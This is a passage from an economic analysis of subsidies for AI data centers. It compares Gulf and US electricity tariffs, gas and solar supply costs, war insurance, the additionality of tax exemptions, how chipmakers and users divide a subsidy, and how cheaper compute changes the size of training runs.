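| Customer | Local price per kWh | US cents per kWh | Campus would pay ($ million a year) |
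|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, on the transmission network | 23.1 fils | 6.3 | 634 |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial over 1 MW | 27.0 fils, 36.6 at summer peak | 7.8 on average | 785 |
| Dubai, industrial | 44 fils with fuel surcharge | 12.0 | 1,207 |
| Saudi Arabia, cloud computing | 18 halalah | 4.8 | 484 |
| Saudi Arabia, industrial | 20 halalah | 5.3 | 537 |
| Saudi Arabia, electricity-heavy, on the transmission network | 12 halalah | 3.2 | 322 |
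| Qatar, business | 0.13 riyals | 3.6 | 360 |

The Dubai price, from DEWA's *Slab Tariff*, applied in June 2026 and excludes value-added tax. The Saudi prices come from Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption*. Qatar's is a general business price from March 2025, taken from GlobalPetrolPrices' *Qatar electricity prices*, which attributes it to the state utilities. The Qatari price is therefore a weaker guide to what a gigawatt-scale user would pay.

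At the American price of 7.5 cents, the campus would pay $755 million. Abu Dhabi's published price is therefore only moderately cheap, and Dubai's is expensive. But data centers in the UAE usually sign long-term contracts with the state buyer, according to Chambers, and the contract prices can differ from the published tariff.

Saudi Arabia has offered cloud companies a special electricity price since 2021. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* called it one of the cheapest in the world. Companies must register with the communications regulator and apply for it, according to CST's *Electricity consumption tariff requirements*. An ordinary commercial customer pays 32 halalah per kilowatt-hour for most of its power. The discount is worth $376 million a year to the baseline campus compared with the commercial price, and $54 million compared with the factory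 price.

The 12-halalah price is for businesses whose electricity makes up at least 20% of their operating costs, excluding raw materials. An AI campus would easily qualify if its operating costs left out the chips, but not if they included depreciation, because electricity would then be about 6% of the total. The difference between the cloud price and the 12-halalah price is $161 million a year.

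It is unclear which price a very large AI site would get. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Saudi energy research center KAPSARC, notes that the government had yet to decide the exact tariff for data centers. In August 2026, the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026) offered investors "globally competitive tariffs, locked in for 15 years". The guarantee would itself be worth $101 million a year to a campus with a fixed price if the kingdom raised its general tariffs by one cent.

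### Valuing the gas at its export price

Gas supplies about 71% of the UAE's electricity, and nuclear plants supply most of the rest. The nuclear plants would run with or without a new campus, so gas is the right fuel to use when pricing the extra demand. The price gap per megawatt-hour is then:

(gas price × gas burned) + plant + grid − tariff

The example below values gas at $8 per million British thermal units after freight, the same illustrative price as in the earlier Gulf example. A combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to make more electricity, uses about 6.5 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, compared with about 9.5 million for a simple gas turbine.

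The plant cost comes from Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt gas plant that TAQA is building to supply data centers. It will cost 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million), according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025). EWEC will buy its power for 24 years. Spread over those 24 years at a 6% return and 90% use, the construction cost comes to $10 per megawatt-hour. The costs of operation ($5 per megawatt-hour) and the grid ($10) are assumptions. The grid figure is close to the transmission charge in the PJM example.

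| Per megawatt-hour | Combined-cycle plant | Simple gas turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Gas at $8 | $52 | $76 |
| Building the plant | $10 | $10 |
| Operating the plant | $5 | $5 |
| Grid | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost | $77 | $101 |
| Abu Dhabi transmission tariff | $63 | $63 |
| Price gap | $14 | $38 |
| Gap for the baseline campus | $142 million a year | $384 million a year |

Whether Abu Dhabi's tariff is a subsidy depends on what gas is worth. With the combined-cycle plant, the gap disappears if gas is worth less than about $5.80 and grows to $404 million a year at $12. With the simple turbine, it disappears below about $4 and grows to $767 million a year at $12.

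The type of plant matters almost as much. Chambers describes Al Dhafra as a gas turbine plant on an accelerated schedule and Al Nouf, a second project, as a combined-cycle plant of up to 3.3 gigawatts. If Al Dhafra uses simple-cycle turbines, the first data centers could receive a large subsidy that shrinks once more efficient plants open.

The export price suits Qatar best because the country sells gas around the world. With gas at $8, supplying the baseline campus from a combined-cycle plant would cost $416 million a year more than the campus would pay at the general business price. The Peninsula reports that Qatar's utility buys surplus solar power from its customers at 0.237 riyals per kilowatt-hour. That is over 80% more than the utility charges businesses, so either it is subsidizing rooftop solar or its business price is well below the value of the power.

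The war with Iran complicates even Qatar's case by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. As long as gas can't leave the country, the price gap could vanish even if a data center pays the same as before.

Saudi Arabia plans to use its new gas at home, according to Greg Priddy, an energy expert quoted in Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch?*, so the export price of gas is a poor benchmark there. The export price of oil may be a better one, since oil still fuels more than a third of the kingdom's electricity. An older oil-fired plant needs about 1.7 barrels per megawatt-hour, so supplying the baseline campus would take about 17 million barrels a year. At an assumed $70 a barrel, that oil would sell for $1.2 billion, while the campus would pay $484 million for its electricity.

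Ellen Wald, another expert in the article, argues that the Saudis "essentially pay nothing" when they burn crude, because it costs them less than $10 a barrel to produce. Priddy adds that they could pump an extra half a million barrels a day for data centers without reducing exports, and the baseline campus would need less than a tenth of that. Their argument holds for oil that has no buyer today, but oil left in the ground can be sold later, so its value lies somewhere between the production cost and the export price. The same reasoning applies to new gas used for a data center if that gas would otherwise replace oil in power plants.

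### Solar power around the clock

Abu Dhabi is also building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady 1 gigawatt. During the day, the panels will supply the full gigawatt and charge the batteries, which can then supply it for up to 19 hours.

A rough estimate of its cost can start from the record low price that Alshehri and colleagues cite for a Saudi solar farm, 1.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output, they produce 11.4 million megawatt-hours a year:

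11.4 million MWh × $10.40 = $118 million a year

Batteries at an assumed $150 per kilowatt-hour would cost $2.85 billion, or $293 million a year over 15 years at 6%. Together they come to $47 for each megawatt-hour delivered, or $57 with grid costs included. The Abu Dhabi tariff is $63, so a campus paying it would receive no subsidy through the price and would pay the state about $60 million a year more than its power cost to supply.

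If the solar power cost twice the record price, the total would be about $70, and the campus would receive a subsidy of roughly $77 million a year. Either way, the gap is much smaller with low-cost solar than with gas at $12. Gulf officials who call their cheap power a natural advantage have a better case for solar than for gas.

Some support could still be hidden in the cost of the solar plant. In Abu Dhabi the state provides the site, perhaps sometimes for a nominal rent, and a state-backed company usually owns 60% of a renewable project. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the region's low power prices mainly to long-term contracts with a single government buyer. Such a contract protects investors from weak demand, so they accept a lower return. The government bears that risk instead, and a data center benefits without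 paying the government for doing so.

Large users' choices may soon test whether the tariff is below cost. The Abu Dhabi Department of Energy's *Use of Solar Photovoltaic and Battery Energy Storage Systems for Self Supply* (2026) took effect in February and lets customers build such systems for their own use. Most Middle Eastern countries don't let a data center buy directly from an independent power plant, as Hundt and colleagues explain, so building its own is the main alternative to the state's power. If campus owners choose the state's power even where they have the land to build, the tariff is probably attractive, though speed could also explain that choice.

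### Abu Dhabi's planned data center tariff

At the World Future Energy Summit in early 2026, Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy presented plans for a separate data center tariff. According to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*, the tariff would be "cost-reflective", meaning that large users would pay what it costs to supply them without shifting costs to households or small businesses. Customers might also be able to choose their mix of renewable and conventional power.

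There is no sign that the tariff was in force by early December 2026. The published transmission price applies until the end of 2027, and in July Chambers still said data centers bought power through individual long-term contracts. The plan therefore shows what officials intend but is not evidence of what anyone pays.

It does weaken the claim that Abu Dhabi's strategy depends on selling power at a loss. Syed Fawad Ali Gilani, a director at the department, said he wanted prices "comparable to anywhere else in the world", according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi To Launch Dedicated Power Tariff For AI Data Centre Expansion*. The department could achieve this and recover its full costs if supply costs $77 per megawatt-hour, which is close to the American benchmark of $75. If supply costs $101, it would have to give up one of these goals.

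The outcome also depends on what the state charges its own power plants for gas. If a plant received gas at $3 when it was worth $8, the total cost of combined-cycle power would be about $45 per megawatt-hour. A tariff at that level would recover the utility's costs in full but leave a gap of $32 per megawatt-hour, or $327 million a year for the baseline campus. The tariff could still fairly be called "cost-reflective" by the standard Saudi Arabia accepted when it joined the WTO.

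In the northern emirates, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2026 Regarding Administrative Penalties* (2026) penalizes utility customers who run data centers or other unauthorized businesses on a reduced electricity tariff meant for homes or farms. The rule is mainly useful against small operators and has little bearing on a gigawatt campus with its own contract.

### What drives cost in the KAPSARC study

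Alshehri and colleagues estimated the cost of computing at a Saudi data center over 15 years. They added up the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and maintenance, discounted at 10% a year, and divided the total by the discounted amount of computing. The result is the price per unit of computing at which the site would break even. They then changed one input at a time.

Utilization and hardware efficiency affected the cost of compute most, followed by the electricity tariff and PUE. At around 10% utilization, the cost was more than $3.40 per quintillion operations, compared with about $0.50 near the study's standard assumption of 80%. The study found that doubling the 4.8-cent tariff at a site with a PUE of 1.7 raised the cost by at least 10%, though its inputs imply an increase closer to 20%. The same inputs imply that a fall in utilization from 80% to 60% raises the cost by 27%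 at the standard PUE of 1.5.

The study probably overstates the importance of electricity because it assumes a capital cost of $10,000 per kilowatt, about a quarter of the baseline's. For the baseline campus, doubling a 4.8-cent tariff would add $484 million a year, or about 5% of the total cost with financing. This strengthens the study's main recommendation that Saudi policymakers focus on efficiency and steady use, because further tariff cuts would bring limited benefits. The advice comes from a Saudi energy institute, which might have been expected to promote cheap power.

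The study also repeats a claim that Saudi tariffs let operators cut total costs by up to 30% compared with similar markets, but the study's own model doesn't support this. For the tariff alone to produce a 30% saving, the other market would have to charge about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the American price.

A tariff of 5 cents instead of 7.5 saves the baseline campus:

10.07 billion kWh × $0.025 = $252 million a year

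The saving of about $252 million a year is 3% of the campus's yearly cost before financing. Hotter weather could reduce it. If the campus had a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.15, it would use an extra 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing $110 million at 5 cents each. In each year of operation, the remaining saving of $142 million is worth less than two weeks of avoided delay.

### Zones, landlords and the 5-gigawatt campus

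Hundt and colleagues report that Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia use special economic zones to offer data centers lower power prices and simpler permits. In the UAE's free zones, companies can be fully foreign-owned and pay no corporate tax on qualifying income. The usual rate is 9%, so the exemption saves them $90 million on each $1 billion of qualifying profit. But since 2025 the UAE has applied a minimum tax of 15% to large multinational groups, which would remove the benefit for many companies able to build a gigawatt campus.

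The Saudi catalogue offers investors reserved land with attractive leases and available infrastructure, and makes the ministry's AI Office their single point of contact. It also offers funding for construction and equipment. This funding is direct support, as are sovereign fund investments in companies such as Saudi Arabia's Humain, so both should be counted separately from indirect subsidies.

Cheap land is worth little in the Gulf, as in Kentucky. Developers benefit more when a state controls both the land and the utility, because it can settle the location, power contract and grid connection together. Power plants and transmission lines in the UAE also don't generally require public hearings. Developers still need separate environmental, construction and grid approvals, and Chambers warns that a condition in one can affect another.

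Abu Dhabi is using this control to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, and Stargate UAE is to be the first gigawatt. At full power, the campus would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a quarter of the UAE's electricity demand in 2025. Hundt and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all the country's data centers will use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use 10 at full power, so Wood Mackenzie must be assuming that much of the campus will be late or lightly used.

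The emirate will need a larger grid in any case. It has set aside almost $82 billion over ten years to expand its grid and make it cleaner, according to Warner (2026), in *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future*. Rahman (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*, reports that generating capacity will reach 50 gigawatts. If the state accepted a return one percentage point below normal on the whole sum, a campus drawing 1.15 gigawatts would receive roughly:

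$82 billion × 1% × 1.15 ÷ 50 = $19 million a year

Saudi Arabia's electricity company invested 74 billion riyals (nearly $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% of it on the grid, according to an analyst in the energy newsletter MEES. The article gives the dollar figure as $9.7 billion, which is too low. The analyst thinks the likely bottleneck for Gulf data centers is transmission lines and substations rather than the number of power plants. In September 2026 the Saudi grid company agreed to cooperate with Humain on supplying an AI site in Riyadh, according to OGN's *Saudi Energy signs three agreements to support AI, data centre growth*.

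### A two-month lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power at about 22 months in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. At the monthly rate used for American sites, getting power two months sooner is worth $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion to a 1-gigawatt campus. Largely because of this lead, the UAE ranks first among ten countries in their model, with a life-cycle value 3.5% above that of an American site.

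The lead is small enough to disappear on a single project. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power in 13 months. Workers started clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, so the project would take 18 months even if it opened in December 2026. A similar data center in the emirate of Ajman was more than a year late, according to Epoch AI.

The US government also controls part of the timetable, because the chips need its export approval. Epoch AI notes that reported agreements suggest G42 or Oracle can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the UAE. At that rate, and at Abilene's ratio of chips to power, filling a 1-gigawatt site would take nearly five years. Fewer chips would fill the site if they were newer models, which each draw more power, but faster permits in Abu Dhabi still can't make up for a shortage of export licenses.

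### The cost of the war

The UAE's ranking as the best location is based on peacetime conditions. The war with Iran that began in early 2026 has since disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which builders use to import materials, and an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data center in the region. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE by name. Some developers have changed their in-person work rules, and skilled staff may demand extra pay for the danger.

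Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war and a prolonged one. In their model, a short war delays construction by six months, raises the cost of everything except IT equipment by 10%, and requires war insurance costing 0.5% of capital cost a year. Together these make the UAE site worth 1.7% less than the American one. A prolonged war doubles all three burdens and leaves the UAE site 7.8% behind, in sixth place. The next table gives estimates of each burden for the baseline campus, using the model's figures for losses from delay in the United States and twelve years of insurance discounted at 6%.

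| Burden | Short war ($ billion) | Prolonged war ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Higher construction costs | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| War insurance | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Total | 6.2 | 10.9 |

The totals are close to the losses the model's percentages imply, about $5.2 billion and $11.3 billion. Delay accounts for roughly half of each. Even in the short war, insurance costs $190 million a year, more than the $122 million the campus would save by paying Abu Dhabi's published tariff instead of the American price.

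Insurance prices rose much further than either scenario assumes. After the fighting started, $100 million of cover reportedly cost $5 million, 19 times as much as before, and insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. At that rate, insuring the whole baseline campus would cost $1.9 billion a year, compared with about $100 million before the war. Few owners would pay so much for long. If the state insured the campus at the old price, the indirect subsidy would be far larger than any of the price gaps above, though there is no public evidence that Abu Dhabi has offered to do so.

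The state of construction is also uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of Stargate UAE, taken in November 2025 before the war, shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of work on the other eight needed for the full gigawatt. Epoch AI forecasts 1 gigawatt by January 2028, assuming that work on those eight began within months of the image. If the war delayed the whole campus by a year, the loss would be about $5.4 billion, equal to 21 years of savings from 5-cent power.

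## Checking who keeps the benefit and what would have been built anyway

Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Gulf saves a campus about $250 million a year. That saving adds nothing to the world's computing power if the owner would otherwise have installed the same chips in Texas, and it doesn't reach a model developer if the developer's rent stays the same.

### Gains for a state, a country and the world

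In 2009 North Carolina and Virginia were competing for an Apple data center. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Minnesota's exemption, describes what happened. When Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million to the company over three decades, and Apple built there. If the incentive decided Apple's choice, it moved the data center from one state to another with no gain to the United States as a whole.

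Additionality therefore depends on whose gain the analyst is measuring. A state gains a site if the company would otherwise have built in another state, and a country gains one if the company would otherwise have built abroad. The world gains a site, and total compute rises, only if nobody would have built it otherwise. Most research covers the gain to a state, because states pay for the incentives and commission the studies.

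### Where Virginia's 90% comes from

The "but for" percentage is the share of supported activity that would not have come without the incentive. Bartik's *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) reviews 34 American estimates from 30 studies. It concludes that typical incentives tip the decision for 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them, and that many of the studies overestimate the effect. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) gives a far higher figure of 90% for Virginia's data centers, as an upper limit.

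Both results draw on Bartik's work. JLARC estimated that the exemption was worth 21% of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then looked up an incentive of that size on a scale Bartik had developed. A typical incentive is much smaller relative to costs, so it sways fewer companies. JLARC did not compare Virginia with similar states that had no exemption. It warned that its method accounts only for costs, and that nobody can verify executives' motives.

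The 21% figure is a poor measure of the exemption's value to an AI campus. Virginia's sales tax is at most 7%, so the exemption can't equal 21% of any total that includes the exempt equipment. JLARC must have left most of the equipment out of operating costs, but a company choosing a site has to pay for it. For the baseline campus, the exemption saves $388 million a year at Virginia's rate, or 4.8% of the total yearly cost.

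A simple rule reproduces JLARC's answer. It assumes that a 1% difference in cost moves about 10% of activity:

share due to the incentive = 1 − (1 − incentive ÷ cost)¹⁰

| Incentive as a share of cost | Cost used | Share of activity due to it |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | JLARC's operating costs | 91% |
| 4.8% | Baseline campus's total yearly cost | 39% |
| 2% | Construction investment in hyperscale counties | 18% |

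The 2% comes from a study of counties with hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve the biggest technology companies, by Brookings, a Washington research organization. The study found that power, land and fiber-optic cable drive where these sites are built. The exponent of 10 is a reconstruction that fits JLARC's figure, so the lower two rows are only indicative. They do show that the choice of cost accounts for most of the gap between 90% and Bartik's range, even when the assumption about how companies behave stays the same.

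*Data Centers in Virginia* (JLARC, 2024) gives a different figure of about 90% for the share of the state's data center industry that uses the exemption. This figure doesn't measure how many sites the exemption attracted, since a company that would have come anyway will still claim it.

Justice and Shepherd had better data than JLARC did in 2019. They estimated data center employment in every state from a national list of sites and their floor area, then used a regression to separate the effect of exemptions from the effects of electricity prices, wages, the supply of workers and each state's permanent features. They attribute 50% of Minnesota's data center activity in 2013, and 24% in 2024, to its exemption. Even these estimates could be too high, because a state may pass an exemption when it already expects data centers to come.

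The effect of Minnesota's exemption halved, which Justice and Shepherd attribute to competition as other states adopted exemptions or loosened their conditions. The drop suggests that states largely take projects from each other. If Minnesota's exemption had mainly produced data centers that nobody would otherwise have built, its neighbors' exemptions would have done little to reduce its effect.

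The choice of percentage also changes what a state appears to get for its money. JLARC's 2019 estimates imply that Virginia recovered 72 cents in tax revenue for each dollar it waived, assuming that the exemption was responsible for 90% of the activity. At Minnesota's 24%, the state would have recovered:

72 cents × 24 ÷ 90 = 19 cents

### What happened where states withdrew support

A column in Cardinal News (2026) argued that the only way for Virginia to know for certain whether its exemption was a giveaway was to end it and see whether data centers stayed. Other states have begun something like that experiment. Lawmakers in at least eight states introduced repeal bills in spring and summer 2026, according to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*. Alabama tightened its time limits and Oregon paused its subsidies, according to CBPP,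 a budget research group.

It is too early to tell whether projects will leave. Ohio's pause does not affect existing agreements, and the owner of a campus due to open in 2027 probably chose the site before any of these changes. The available evidence comes from individual cases.

Washington State extended its data center tax exemption to three urban counties around Seattle in 2022. Between 2023 and 2026, the extension cost the state $42.4 million and brought 53 permanent jobs but no new data centers, according to a legislative audit described in Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). So the savings must have gone to existing sites, though some of their owners might have left without the tax break. In Oklahoma, consultants found in 2019 that no company had used the state's data processing exemption in five years, as Justice and Shepherd note.

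A Google project in Minnesota also suggests that some data centers would be built without a particular tax break. Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota* reports that the project still won approval after Google dropped its request for an $80 million tax break. But Google also made the project smaller, and it may still qualify for the state's sales tax exemption. One rich company giving up one tax break is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

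The best evidence that tax exemptions affect where data centers are built comes from comparing markets. California and New Jersey have no exemption, and JLARC found that their data center markets are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's financial center. Expensive power and land could explain much of that. Using tax calculations for a model $1 billion data center in 12 jurisdictions, the Tax Foundation also argues that a poor tax structure can drive data centers elsewhere.

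Company representatives described the same kind of move to JLARC, saying that without the exemption they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in Virginia and that development would likely shift to other markets. Even if they are right, this supports a large gain for the state but only a small one for the country.

The next table follows 1,000 megawatts of supported data centers through all three levels. The state share is Minnesota's 24%, and the other two shares are invented.

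| Gain for | Assumption | Megawatts gained |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 24% would not have come without support | 240 |
| The country | 90% of those would have gone to another state | 24 |
| The world | Half of the remainder would have gone abroad | 12 |

A 7% sales tax exemption for a 1-gigawatt campus costs $464 million a year. If the exemption adds only 12 megawatts to the world's total compute capacity, the public pays nearly $39 billion a year per gigawatt added, almost five times the full cost of the baseline campus. An exemption that looks cheap to a state can therefore be a very expensive way to increase compute, though the figure falls quickly under more generous assumptions.

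### How a market divides a subsidy

Sellers can absorb part of a subsidy by raising their prices. How much they take depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers purchase more when the price they pay falls 1%. In a competitive market:

share users keep = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

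With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, users keep 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, of the subsidy. Suppose the subsidy is 3% of the price. Sellers raise their price by 2% and produce 1% more. After the subsidy, users pay 1% less, so they want 1% more, which matches the added supply. Users have therefore kept one of the three percentage points.

AI chips probably have a low supply elasticity over a year or two, because a new chip factory takes years to build. The table shows what would happen to the $1.86 billion exemption on the baseline's first set of IT equipment if every buyer worldwide received the same 7% relief. The demand elasticity is 1 throughout, and all the elasticities are illustrative.

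| Situation | Supply elasticity | Users keep | Saving for the baseline campus | Increase in equipment sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories already full | 0.1 | 9% | $0.17 billion | 0.6% |
| Some room to expand | 0.5 | 33% | $0.62 billion | 2.3% |
| Time to build new factories | 3 | 75% | $1.39 billion | 5.3% |

The last column shows the gain in worldwide compute. When chip factories are full, chipmakers and their suppliers take most of the subsidy and produce hardly anything extra. China's reported power discounts for sites that use domestic chips could likewise let the makers of those chips charge more.

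If only one small site gets the discount, though, its owner keeps nearly the whole $1.86 billion, because the campus buys too few chips to affect the world price and can buy more at that price. Most of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

American exemptions are no longer a small part of the market. Reason Foundation counts 38 states that passed data center incentives between 2008 and 2025. Chipmakers have probably already captured part of the exemptions' value through higher prices. If one state repeals its exemption alone, chip prices hardly move, so its data centers pay the full tax. If all the states repealed theirs together, chipmakers would have to absorb some of the tax by lowering prices.

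The formula is less reliable when one company dominates a market, as Nvidia does in AI chips. A dominant seller may keep its price below what buyers would pay and ration its chips. Buyers would then keep their subsidies, but the subsidies still wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

Power may also be scarcer than chips. A faster grid connection immediately adds to the world's compute if chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of one, but only changes where chips go if every chip already has a site waiting. Support for sites is therefore worth most to the world when chipmakers produce chips faster than builders can provide power.

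The saving must still pass from the owner of the equipment to the model developer. A developer that buys its own servers and rents only the hall receives a sales tax exemption directly. By JLARC's count, 135 of the 159 users of Virginia's exemption in June 2017 were tenants of shared data centers. If a developer rents chips by the hour, its contract determines when it benefits. Under a fixed price, the owner keeps the saving until the contract ends, while a price based on the owner's costs passes it on at once. Google owns many of the chips on which it trains models, so it keeps whatever part of the saving higher chip prices don't absorb.

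### Land and turbines

The supply of good sites can be even harder to expand than the supply of chips. Suppose a county waives $2.1 billion in property tax over twelve years for the baseline campus, and only one plot in the county has a strong enough power line. Two developers bidding for that plot could each offer up to $2.1 billion more than its ordinary price of about $380 million and be no worse off than at a site without the waiver. The landowner could end up with most of the tax relief. If the county had dozens of suitable plots, competition between landowners would leave most of the relief with the developer.

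Faster air permits could enrich turbine makers in a similar way. If every developer gets a permit sooner, they all bid for the same limited number of gas turbines. In the Carnegie model, doubling turbine prices reduces the value of a 1-gigawatt site that generates its own power by $1.7 billion, about as much as a delay of three or four months. A developer that saved six months on its permit would still come out ahead after paying double, so manufacturers could raise prices substantially. A developer that has already ordered its turbines at a fixed price keeps the gain.

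### Why subsidized power moved bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining shows how computing can relocate when electricity is its main running cost. Miners use specialized chips to compete to add entries to the currency's ledger and earn new coins. In 2021 China, until then the leading location for mining, banned it, so miners shipped machines abroad within months. Cheap power helped determine where they went. Many machines went to the United States and to Kazakhstan, where coal power was cheap and the state held prices down. Kazakhstan's grid then ran short of electricity, the government cut miners off and raised their taxes, and many left. Subsidized power also attracted miners to Iran.

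A miner might spend 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on electricity. Halving the price of power would raise what is left after paying for it from 40 cents to 70. In the Carnegie model, an AI chip that earns $10 an hour uses about 20 cents' worth of power, so halving the price would raise what is left from $9.80 to $9.90.

Moving also costs an AI company far more than a bitcoin miner. The baseline campus's buildings and equipment cost $844,000 an hour, so a month offline would cost its owner about $610 million, more than half-price power would save in a year and a half. A miner can run machines in a shipping container with a modest internet connection, while an AI campus needs liquid cooling, fast links between chips and, in many countries, American export approval. Miners earn the same bitcoin reward everywhere, but an AI company's customers may care which government can access their data.

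New AI sites are easier to influence than existing ones. Half-price power would cut the baseline's yearly cost by 4.6%. Under the rule that reproduces JLARC's figure, this saving could decide the location of nearly 40% of projects choosing between otherwise similar places. But the rule comes from American states, and countries differ in far more than cost. A quick connection to a large supply of power may attract AI companies more than a low price. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, began by mining bitcoin with waste gas from oil fields, and its experience with power carried over to AI even though the economics changed.

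### Support for riskier projects and weaker firms

All these estimates treat support as a sum of money. Lenders may also see support as a sign that a government wants the project to succeed and will help if a permit or power line is delayed. If that lowered the cost of financing the baseline campus from 10% to 9%, the owner would save about $265 million a year, roughly a third of its power bill, even if the government never spent anything.

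In 2015 Virginia passed a small income tax break for companies that build data centers for their own use, which JLARC projected would cost the state only $1.2 million over seven years. No company had used it by the end of the 2017 tax year, yet company representatives said it had been instrumental in attracting large investments. Perhaps they valued the sign of political support far more than the money. They may also have exaggerated how much tax breaks matter when speaking to the people who decide whether to keep them, which would be a reason to discount the other interviews too.

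Political backing is worth less if it doesn't last. Companies told JLARC that they consider costs over 15 to 20 years when choosing a site. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google were at risk of losing tax exemptions meant to last for decades.

A company that can't pay for a site out of its own cash has more to gain from a sales tax exemption. Suppose lenders cover 80% of the baseline's $37.9 billion but won't lend against sales tax. The owner has to supply the other $7.6 billion, and without an exemption it would need another $1.9 billion, a quarter more. Microsoft could pay that and still build the site, but a smaller cloud company might have to shrink the campus or give up the project, even if it expected to make a profit.

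Tax exemptions are a poor way to help weaker companies. JLARC found that about 30 data center companies claimed Virginia's exemption in fiscal 2023 and saved $929 million. The Commonwealth Institute reports that the top five received 82% of the savings, which is roughly $150 million each on average, compared with about $7 million for each of the others. JLARC counts tenants' savings as the building owner's, so some smaller companies may have gained more than these figures show. A loan guarantee or a long-term power contract would help a weaker company more for the same money, because it makes lenders more willing to finance the project.

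Helping weaker companies can matter even when it adds no compute. If chips are scarce, a new cloud company fills its campus with chips that a richer rival would have bought. The world's total compute stays about the same, but a model developer that rents from the new company may be able to train a model it otherwise could not.

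## Calculating whether larger training runs become worthwhile

A developer that pays less for compute can train a larger model or keep the savings. Its choice depends on how quickly earnings rise with the size of the training run.

### Where profit from a bigger run ends

Suppose a training run of size C earns a·C^β over the life of the model, and each unit of compute costs p. The number a reflects the size of the market, and β measures how fast earnings rise with compute. If β is 0.5, a run four times as large earns twice as much. The profit is:

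a·C^β − p·C

As long as β is below 1, each extra unit of compute earns a little less than the one before. Profit therefore rises, peaks and falls. The peak comes where the last unit earns exactly what it costs, which is where aβ·C^(β−1) = p. Solving for C gives the stopping point:

C* = (aβ ÷ p)^(1 ÷ (1 − β))

At β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a 10% price cut makes the best run 1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23 times as large.

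A less generous assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of compute adds the same number of dollars. Earnings are then a·ln C, and the developer stops adding compute at C = a ÷ p, which means it spends the same sum whatever the price. A 10% price cut therefore buys 11% more compute.

The table shows how much larger the best run becomes. The figures in brackets show how long frontier training compute would take to grow by that much at 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave in November 2026.

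| Cut in the price of compute | Logarithmic returns | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% (2 weeks) | 11% (3 weeks) | 29% (8 weeks) |
| 10% | 11% (3 weeks) | 23% (7 weeks) | 69% (17 weeks) |
| 20% | 25% (7 weeks) | 56% (14 weeks) | 205% (36 weeks) |

If the trend had continued, developers would have reached the larger size about seven weeks later anyway. To bring a run forward by a full year, a government would have to cut the price of compute by 80% if returns are logarithmic, 55% if β = 0.5 or 28% if β = 0.8.

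These increases assume that developers adjust run size precisely when the price falls, but they may have little reason to, because profit changes little with run size near the most profitable size. A developer that kept its planned run size after a 10% price cut would give up only 1% of its potential profit at β = 0.5, and 8% at β = 0.8. Nobody can predict a model's earnings to within 1%, so the forecasting error could easily exceed the gain from adjusting run size to a small subsidy.

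### How fast earnings rise with compute

The technical half of β comes from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance. A language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls as a small power of training compute. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) uses an exponent of −0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 29%.

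β also depends on how earnings respond to model quality. If earnings are proportional to a model's quality raised to the power r, with quality measured as the inverse of its error, then β = 0.15 × r. An r of 3.3 gives β = 0.5, and an r of 5.3 gives β = 0.8. The same paper predicts that profit will keep rising with training compute, which requires an r of about 7. β is then 1 or above, so there is no stopping point and the developer continues until it runs out of compute or data.

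Some evidence also supports logarithmic returns. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step, while training compute has multiplied. If customers paid the same for every point, earnings would rise with the logarithm of compute. But they might pay far more for the point at which a model can finish a day's work unsupervised than for the ten points before it.

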